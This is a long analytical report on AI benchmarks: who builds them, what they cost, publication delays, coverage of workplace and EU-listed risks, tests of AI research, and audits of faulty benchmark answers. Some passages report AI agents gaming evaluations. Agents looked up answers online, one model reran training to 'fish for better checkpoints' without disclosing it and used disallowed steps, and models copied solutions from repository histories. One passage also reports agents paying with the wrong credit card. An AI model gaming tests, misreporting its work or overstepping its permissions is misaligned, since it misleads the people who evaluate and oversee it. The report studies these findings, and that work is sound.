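One advantage of automatic marking is that other researchers can repeat a test and get comparable results. Automatically marked tests also aren't limited to simple questions. The agent benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, include repairing software and reproducing the results of research papers.

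Publishing has a more direct effect on whether a test stays secret. NeurIPS requires datasets from accepted papers to be public by the deadline for the final version. Reviewers may accept restricted access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons. The rule makes errors easier to find but contamination more likely, and a fixed set of questions can't be replaced once it is contaminated.

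Publishing a test's answers can make its results less reliable. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Eriksson and colleagues report that the model regularly solved problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Agents can also look up public answers that they weren't trained on. Kapoor and colleagues found some agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, one of the four sites that NeurIPS recommends to authors.

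The publication rule is on record and the harm from public answers is well documented, but it is less clear how much of that harm comes from academic publishing. Codeforces is not an academic benchmark, and companies publish test questions too.

### The bill for testing agents

The cost of running models is the easiest of these pressures to quantify. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, runs many agents under the same conditions. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The agents' 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000 in total, or just under $2 each.

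That paid for no more than two scaffolds per benchmark and one run of each combination of scaffold and model. A single run doesn't show how much a score varies between runs. Five runs of each combination would have cost about $200,000.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the median cost of running one agent through the HAL benchmarks it analyzed was roughly $800. With an expensive model, a single run of GAIA, a 165-task test of general assistance, cost up to $2,829 before discounts for repeated text. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents for DeepSeek R1 to $32 for Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting.

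A leading AI company can easily afford such sums. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. For a small university group, $40,000 may determine whether it can test this year's models or only cheap ones. Ndzomga argues that costs like these keep out independent researchers and small laboratories. Nobody has counted the tests that academics gave up on because of these costs.

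Shortening a test can save money. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails does little to show which agent is better. In the simplest statistical model of test questions, the information from a task with pass rate *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). It peaks at a pass rate of 50% and is still 84% of the maximum at 30% or 70%.

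The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the rankings largely intact. Even under the hardest conditions, where the new agents used a scaffold that was new to the method, the best selection methods ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. A short test may therefore be good enough to show in a paper that one agent beats another, but not to track how much agents have improved. It also depends on someone having already run the full test on earlier agents. And it can fail if too few tasks are of medium difficulty, as with SciCode, a science programming test that had only four such tasks.

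### Models improve during review

Papers for NeurIPS 2025 were due by 15 May. The conference sent decisions on 18 September, and final versions were due by 23 October, a little over five months after the submission deadline. In 2026 the wait for a decision was two weeks longer.

The time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, gives a rough idea of how much models change during review. It has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of 2.6 during a five-month review and 3.2 during a six-month one. At the slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

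Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 110 minutes when researchers submit a paper, and every task in their test takes a person four hours. The model fails most of them. By the time the final version appears, the best model has a horizon of about five hours and passes most of them. A test with tasks from ten minutes to several weeks would stay useful much longer, so a slow review does the most harm to tests with a narrow range of difficulty. The calculation assumes that other abilities improve as fast as the software skills on which the time horizon is based, and they may not.

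Most authors can avoid much of this delay by posting a preprint, a version of the paper put online before review. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that most influential benchmarks were released as preprints, without rigorous peer review. Anthropic reported GPQA scores four months after the test's release, less than one NeurIPS cycle. Companies also reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, before the paper appeared in *Nature*.

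A preprint cuts the wait to use a finished test from months to days, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to write the questions and run the models. The scores in the paper still go out of date unless someone keeps testing new models, and academics get little credit for that work. Companies may also begin to advertise their scores before reviewers find a mistake in a preprint.

### Research, product and policy

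In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford, interviewed 19 people about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports that all 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but only the researchers generally treated a higher score as success in itself.

The leader of an AI team said that if an academic paper "doesn't beat the benchmark, it won't get published". Another researcher said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher". Both were talking about papers that propose new methods. Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, papers about evaluation don't have to beat earlier results, but a researcher with a new training method still has to convince reviewers that it works.

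The product staff wanted to know whether a model would do a particular job. A bad score could prompt them to look for a mistake, but they seldom made a decision based on a good score alone. One software developer had never seen a company decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. He also called the questions in MMLU, one of the most widely used tests, "awful". Several interviewees were writing their own tests, and one company had given up on automatic tests and checked its models' answers by hand.

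Rankings were a problem for policy because they don't show how dangerous or capable any model is. One research scientist said that policymakers need to know what models can do in absolute terms. The cheaper agent tests are weakest at measuring this, because they preserve the order of the agents better than their scores.

Eriksson and colleagues similarly describe academics as interested in methods and under pressure to publish quickly, companies as interested in sales, and regulators as responsible for what happens when people use the models. A benchmark that serves one of these groups well may be of little use to the others.

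The interviews give the best first-hand account of these incentives, but 19 people are too few to show how common a view is. All of them were in the United States, 16 were men, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts. The interviews are also more than two years old and took place before most of the agent benchmarks in HAL had results for more than a few models. The complaints about multiple-choice tests may be less relevant now that companies report more tests of agents.

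### What universities add

Academic publishing rewards new datasets, but it also produces most of the criticism of existing ones. Academics can build a career on showing that popular tests are flawed, while a company that has just advertised its score on a test has little reason to look for flaws in it. Since 2026, NeurIPS has explicitly invited papers that show such flaws.

HAL shows what this kind of work can find. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help read the agents' logs, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. Besides the agents that looked up answers, they found some that paid for flights with the wrong credit card, which a simple score might not reveal. They threw out one scaffold's results after discovering that it leaked test data, although the runs had already cost a significant amount. More reasoning lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons they ran.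 On one science benchmark, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

The HAL paper also made new comparisons. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. Ndzomga, a co-author of the paper, later used the published results to work out how to run such tests more cheaply, which avoided paying to run all the agents again.

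Academic venues cover subjects that a product launch probably wouldn't. In the NeurIPS track's first year, 7% of accepted papers were on speech recognition, 6% were on mixed types of data such as images with text, and 15% were on ethics, explaining models' decisions, or analyses of earlier work. The track's best paper of 2024 introduced PRISM, a dataset of what people in 75 countries wanted from language models. However, Eriksson and colleagues found repeated complaints that benchmarks mostly test text and that safety tests are almost entirely in English.

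Peer review is useful to organisations outside universities too. METR published its time-horizon method in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, not the datasets track. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new tasks, then compared the times with models' success rates. The published abstract gives a time horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the final version was due in October.

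## Which abilities each kind of organisation tests

*Harder Than the Task* covers 997 benchmarks and finds that most of the well-known ones give the model a clear goal, all the information it needs and permission to act. Many jobs don't provide all three. These benchmarks share those features whoever promotes them, even though academics write tests that reviewers will accept and companies publicise scores that help to sell models.

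### Difficult tasks and difficult workplaces

Two of the paper's researchers work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI companies with experts and test material, and two at Copenhagen Business School. They distinguish technical from organisational difficulty. A task is technically difficult if it is hard even for someone who already has the goal, information and authority to act, and organisationally difficult if the person must first get these from other people.

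In one of their examples, a personnel officer at a newly merged company must work out when a group of employees officially started. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, some of the information is confidential, and there is a deadline, so it matters whom the officer asks first.

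The researchers looked for six organisational conditions: dependence on other people's work, scattered or conflicting information, limits on who may decide, timing, conflicting interests, and circumstances that change during the job. Claude Opus 5.5 read each benchmark's paper and recorded whether the paper mentioned each condition, built it into the test, or reported a separate result for it. The model had to support every "yes" with an exact quotation.

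The industry group contains every benchmark on the Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI lists as of 8 October 2026. For the research community, the team started from about 66,000 papers that six conferences had accepted since 2023. Of these, 6,181 introduced a benchmark, and the team kept those that a conference had given an award or a prominent slot. For companies, the team searched 267 launch posts, model cards and technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and kept benchmarks that at least two of the five reported. The team also collected conference benchmarks whose titles and abstracts suggested organisational or game-like tasks.

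The last three columns give the percentage of benchmarks in each group that treat at least one of the six conditions in that way.

| Group | Benchmarks | Mention | Build in | Measure separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry indices | 106 | 66 | 23 | 13 |
| Honoured conference papers | 321 | 59 | 22 | 17 |
| Company documents | 166 | 62 | 22 | 13 |
| Organisational and game-based | 523 | 93 | 77 | 57 |

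The indices, honoured papers and company documents contain 522 different benchmarks between them, and 118 of these build in at least one condition.

The groups are based on who lists, honours or reports a test, not on who wrote it. GPQA came mainly from New York University, but its paper appeared at a conference outside the six, so it counts for the indices and the companies but not for the research community. The figures therefore show that reviewers, index-keepers and companies pick tests with about the same small amount of organisational content, but not that academics and companies write similar tests. Differences on single conditions are small too. For example, limits on authority appear in 13 of the companies' benchmarks (8%) and 12 of the honoured papers (4%).

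Benchmarks that include a condition usually include a simple version of it. Of the 66 with scattered or conflicting information, 25 give the agent sources that contradict each other, and only four have colleagues who hold some of the knowledge. Of the 27 that limit the agent's authority, 11 use a written policy. Two of the 522 benchmarks, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Lancer, make the agent's task depend on the work of colleagues in an organisation.

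Measuring abilities separately can show why a model fails. τ²-bench, a customer-service test by one of the Mercor researchers, compares an agent that does everything itself with one that must talk a simulated customer through some of the steps. Having to guide the customer cut success by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, a drop that a single overall score would not have shown.

Researchers write tests of organisational work, as the last row of the table shows, but few become prominent. At most 19 of the 523 also appear in an index or in the company group. Games are an imperfect substitute for offices, and only two of the 135 purely game-based tests involve authority. Still, organisational content is becoming more common. Among the prominent benchmarks, one of the 49 published before 2023 builds in a condition, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Part of that rise comes from a recent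 shift in the indices towards tests of agents.

These counts depend on how one model interpreted the papers. When the researchers repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the judgements about built-in conditions. But most of those judgements were "no", so if the 40 resembled the prominent benchmarks, the runs would have agreed on about 86% by chance. A paper may also leave out some details of its tasks. Mercor, for its part, could profit from more demand for workplace tests. The true share could differ substantially from 23%, but any reader of the papers would find it hard to miss that the tasks include almost no colleagues.

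### The risks named in European rules

The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice for builders of the most powerful general-purpose models. It lists 13 capabilities, such as hacking, and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as bias. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. The team came mainly from Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, an AI ethics group.

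Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every question, after its labels were compared with experts' labels on a sample of 597. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities.

More than 100,000 questions were labelled as testing hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. Only 31 tested hacking, 17 knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, and five autonomy. None tested the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate or do AI research. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the code's four main risks and divided each total by the number of questions. The results were 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN threats, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control.

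Both the high and the low totals are easy to misread. The hallucination total is high because any factual question can count, since a wrong answer is a false statement. Loss of control has 844 questions, but only 31 without the 813 that are included because of a label for misalignment with human values. Those 813 mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

Gemini's labels for Humanity's Last Exam look wrong. It marked 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. About 41% of the exam is mathematics, so if the labels were right, at least 15% of the questions would be mathematics problems that also test for this tendency. Only 30 of the 597 questions in the experts' sample came from this exam, so the overall kappa could be good despite such an error.

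The size of the collection is also misleading. MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, although its test has only about 14,000. The larger figure matches the public download, which includes about 100,000 training questions from other datasets. If the team used that download, about half of the study's questions were never part of a test. This would affect the totals more than the averages across benchmarks, in which MMLU counts as one of six. On average, hallucination still accounts for 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions.

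The choice of benchmarks matters most. The team found 23 benchmarks in the documents of five AI companies, selected five of those benchmarks, all from 2022 or earlier, and added Humanity's Last Exam. The team excluded coding and mathematics tests because these seemed to have little direct bearing on safety. It also left out a biological-risk test from the nonprofit SecureBio, although its own table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Tests of AI research also existed by 2025, including METR's RE-Bench, with seven research-engineering problems, and OpenAI's MLE-bench, with 75 data-science competitions.

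The zeros therefore describe older question-and-answer exams and don't show that nobody tested for these dangers. However, they suggest that a company couldn't meet the European code by reporting the exam scores featured in so many launches.

### Three ways to test AI research

*Bench-2-CoP* found no questions that test automated AI research, but at least three new tests of it appeared in the second half of 2026. The ability matters because forecasts of very rapid AI progress often assume that AI systems will soon improve AI themselves. The tests came from different kinds of organisation, and their results at first seem to conflict.

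*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is by a team led from Princeton University that includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute and several other universities. The team gave agents research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have come to differ in character from the data a model was trained on.

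For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors and open web access. The papers' human authors then reviewed the results as if for a conference and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their judgement was much worse. They started with hypotheses similar to those the human authors had tried, then dropped them after weak tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in just over two days and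 made most of the same mistakes.

The team chose the human authors as judges because ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. But these judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. They had spent months on their own work, while no human attempted the questions under the agents' limits. The evidence comes from five runs on two questions, including two pilot runs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews so that others can check the verdict, but published detailed logs for only one question because the human authors' paper on the other was not yet public.

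Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a numerical score instead of a reviewer. Agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human comparison was a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

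On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO brought. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from steps the rules didn't allow. Correcting for both lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and neither write-up made this clear. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

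The test relies on a single invention, which limits what it can show, and SDPO is a hard one to match because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably also have failed. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain that model's failure. The test also soon became outdated, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished the write-up and had probably learned about SDPO in training. Both models still fell short of SDPO's results.

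*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from a group called P-Zero Research, isolates a model's ability to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It gives the model a fixed problem and a coding agent that runs the experiments. A researcher who reaches the same score as an expert with half the computing counts as twice as good. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the benchmark's eight tasks, at least two per task, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt on each task.

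By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in final scores.

The two measures can diverge because returns on experiments diminish. Suppose each doubling of computing adds four points to the score. A model that stays four points ahead of an expert then needs half as much computing to reach any given score. If a doubling later adds only two points, the same lead equals two doublings, and the model needs a quarter as much. Steady gains in score can therefore look like accelerating efficiency. The wide interval and the average of three experts per task are further reasons for caution. The pair also keep the tasks secret, which prevents contamination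 but stops outsiders from judging how closely the tasks resemble real research.

### Why the results can all be right

The tests cover different parts of the job. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem and the score, and a coding agent does the programming. InnovationEval also has a score to aim at, but the model must come up with the idea, build it and notice when it is no good. The Princeton-led test has no score during the work, so the agent must judge whether its evidence would convince an expert. A model may be very good at choosing the next experiment and still fail to see that the project needs a new approach.

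The three tests also set different human standards: the best of a few experts on the same task, a method that had already proved its worth, and the bar for a leading conference. Nobody has yet run the same model through all three, and Opus 5.5 is newer than any model that had to work without knowing the answer in the two tests other than TasteVal. If the abilities in those two tests have improved as fast as the ones in TasteVal, some of the failures may already be out of date.

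Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into six categories with more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Saying only that AI can or can't do AI research leaves out most of that variety.

Model builders test parts of research too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. The model did only slightly better than guessing, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way. Judging a proposal is a different skill from steering an experiment, which TasteVal tests. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release on several kinds of work, including a speed contest in model training and a set of conceptual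 arguments.

The testers' interests don't fully explain these results. The sceptics on the Princeton-led team found that agents failed, but so did Epoch AI, and Anthropic published a test on which its own model did poorly. The kind of organisation probably influenced the method more than the results. University researchers could persuade colleagues to share unpublished papers and spend days on a review, which few companies could arrange when testing a rival's model.

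### Freelance projects and easy questions

Some of the tests that have most widened the range of abilities measured come from outside universities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised Humanity's Last Exam, also produced the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). It gives agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

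In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on a benchmark of projects from a real market, in which judges compared finished work rather than answers to questions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's design makes this sixteenfold rise in 13 months hard to dismiss.

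*Harder Than the Task* finds none of its six organisational conditions in the index or in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. In both, the agent works alone and has all the materials at the start. A freelancer may also have to find out what the client wants, wait for missing files and adapt when the client changes their mind halfway through. The index result therefore doesn't show that AI could take over 41% of freelance jobs.

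Epoch AI has tried to include more of this messiness by testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which the model has to gather some of the context itself. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the scoring guide. In an earlier attempt, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over. One serious mistake can spoil work that meets most of the criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks were ready to use. The tasks also all come from one small employer. Epoch AI's other tests cover subjects including a board game and mistakes in furniture assembly (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

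Kelly and colleagues (2026), at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had got wrong. Most new benchmarks are instead designed to be harder than earlier ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%.

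A small error rate can cause a drop of that size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. This matters more for agents than for models answering exam questions, because one bad step can ruin a long job. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The exam started from known failures, so it probably overstates how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong. But a model builder wrote it, even though model builders would have little reason to advertise the weakness it measures.

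The table below is the author's summary, rather than a count, of the tests described so far. A dash means no clear example has come up, though one may exist.

| Ability | Universities | Independent research organisations | Model builders | Commercial evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge and mathematics | Many of the most widely shared tests | FrontierMath, reruns of other people's tests | A few tests, many reported scores | Reruns of standard tests | – |
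| Writing and repairing software | SWE-bench | METR's time horizons | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer | Reruns of standard tests | – |
| Work that depends on colleagues | TheAgentCompany, many little-used tests | Epoch AI's staff tasks, in part | SWE-Lancer | – | – |
| Professional work done alone | – | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Remote Labor Index (Scale AI) | – |
| AI research | Princeton-led test on unpublished papers | InnovationEval, TasteVal, RE-Bench | MLE-bench, TASTE | – | UK staff in the Princeton-led test |
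| Consistency on easy questions | – | – | Humanity's First Exam | – | – |
| Dangerous abilities | – | SecureBio's biology test | Safety tests in model cards | – | UK tests before release |

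## Audits of benchmark errors and validity

A test can cover an important ability and still measure it badly. It may contain errors, such as a wrong official answer or marking code that rejects good work. It may also have low construct validity, which means that even perfectly marked results would reveal little about the ability in the test's title. Authors can fix errors one question at a time, but low validity usually requires a different test.

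### Wrong answers in expert exams

In July 2025 FutureHouse checked the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers conflicted with that research, even though the exam involved many experts and, as Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, $500,000 in prizes.

A conflict with the literature is a good reason to doubt an answer, though papers can be wrong too. The 29% figure applies only to the two subjects audited, not the whole exam.

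Very hard tests tend to collect wrong answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong, and the question looks difficult. Suppose 5% of draft questions have a wrong official answer, and models fail all of these and 10% of the sound ones. If an author keeps only the questions that models fail, about a third of the official answers in the test will be wrong. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that leading models couldn't answer, so this effect probably accounts for some of its errors. Easier tests have errors too, and academics had found wrong answers in MMLU by 2024.

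Epoch AI found an even higher share of faults in its own FrontierMath benchmark, which it developed with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original version had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, after a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%.

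Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in the new version and dropped 12. It dropped seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only five of the 128 in the easier tiers, perhaps because few people can repair a research-level problem.

Scores rose on the corrected version, but the models' ranking stayed similar. This would be expected if every model failed the faulty problems, regardless of its mathematical ability. If *e* is the share of faulty problems and *a* is a model's accuracy on the sound ones, the model's score is *a*(1 − *e*), so the errors reduce every score by the same proportion. With *e* at 42%, two models that solve 60% and 50% of the sound problems would score 35% and 29%. The old FrontierMath was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it understated their mathematical ability.

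### SWE-bench Verified, from Princeton to retirement

The Princeton-led group released the original SWE-bench in 2023, with problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write the repair itself. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, so other correct repairs can fail them.

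OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or faults in the problems were limiting progress. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be faulty. In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. In 26, they checked for extra functions, and the other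 seven had other faults.

One problem requires changing a program so that its diagrams show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original human repair but not in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another problem, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the original repair fixed, but the tests check all three.

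If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model was less than three points below that, although it was 19 points below the nominal maximum of 100%.

Some models passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Errors and contamination make each other worse, because a test that requires an unstated name unfairly favors models that have seen the repair.

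OpenAI also checked for contamination directly by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and having it question three other models over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some problems or repairs, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. This is convincing evidence that the models were trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

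### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The recommendation lasted five months. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

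An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

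These figures cast doubt on the top score. Between 23% and 25% of the tasks had faults that should make correct solutions fail, not counting those whose tests check too little. A model that failed all of these tasks could score no more than about 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed some of them by guessing what the tests required, or by remembering or finding the repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

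OpenAI had an interest in these audits, since faulty tests can lower its own models' scores. But it had also helped create SWE-bench Verified and had publicly recommended SWE-Bench Pro. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't repeat its count of faulty tasks because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI didn't say which tasks it had judged faulty.

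### Terminal-Bench 2

Careful authors also miss errors. Terminal-Bench 2 tests agents on command-line tasks. Its creators gave each task an average of three hours of human review and used an agent to look for ways to cheat. Gabor then gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate how well the tests covered the task.

The model gave low marks to 15 tasks. Gabor checked them by hand and found that its criticisms of two were mistaken. He lacked the expertise to judge three more, and he considers the other ten faulty. In one of those ten, an agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version. The finished files are already in a visible folder, so the agent could copy them and pass without merging anything. In another, the official solution violates the task's instructions.

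Gabor discloses that he was a research fellow at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for this kind of audit. He published the ratings and his notes, so readers can check each case, which they can't do with OpenAI's audits. But Opus 4.5 rated only how well the tests covered each task, and Gabor reviewed only the tasks with low ratings, so he may have missed other faults.

### Using models' answers to find bad questions

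Checking every question by hand is slow. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford developed for deciding which questions to check first. It uses statistics from educational testing theory to look for unusual patterns in the answers of many models. For example, a question is suspicious if models that do well on the rest of the test keep getting it wrong. A language model then reviews the suspicious questions and explains what might be wrong, and a person decides whether they are flawed.

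Across nine popular benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged had real flaws. Stanford AI Lab calls this measure "precision@k", the share of faulty questions among the *k* most suspicious. High precision means reviewers waste little time on sound questions, but it doesn't measure how many errors the method misses. Some errors are probably hard for it to catch, because a question will look normal if most models have memorised the same wrong official answer.

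The Stanford HAI article also says that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid. But the method examines individual questions, so the figure probably means one in twenty questions.

In one benchmark the correct answer was "$5", and the marking code rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Such faults can change rankings because models lose points for how they format answers. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second after one benchmark was corrected. FrontierMath's rankings hardly changed, although far more of its problems were faulty. Rankings are most likely to change when models score almost equally on the valid questions, because a few faulty ones can then decide the order.

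### Error rates with different denominators

The table gives the results of the audits together with what each percentage is a percentage of.

| Benchmark | Auditor | What counted as a fault | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse | Official answer conflicts with published research | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | 29% |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Problem needed correction or removal | All 350 problems | 42% |
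| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Faulty tests or description | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | Faulty tests or instructions | All 731 public tasks, of which OpenAI reviewed 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Gabor | Mostly tests that could pass wrong work | 15 tasks with low ratings from a model | 67% |
| Nine benchmarks | Koyejo and Truong | Any demonstrable flaw | The most suspicious questions | Up to 84% |

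As a share of the full benchmark, SWE-bench Verified has fewer known faults than SWE-Bench Pro, although the figures here make it look about twice as bad. Auditors found 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, which is 59% of the 138 they checked but 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. In SWE-Bench Pro, engineers found 249 broken tasks, which is 87% of the tasks they looked at but 34% of the full set.

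Definitions of an error differ just as much. A chemistry answer that conflicts with a paper, a mathematics problem with a fatal error and a test that requires an unstated function name are all faults, but they don't affect scores in the same way. A wrong official answer usually lowers scores, while tests that check too little raise them.

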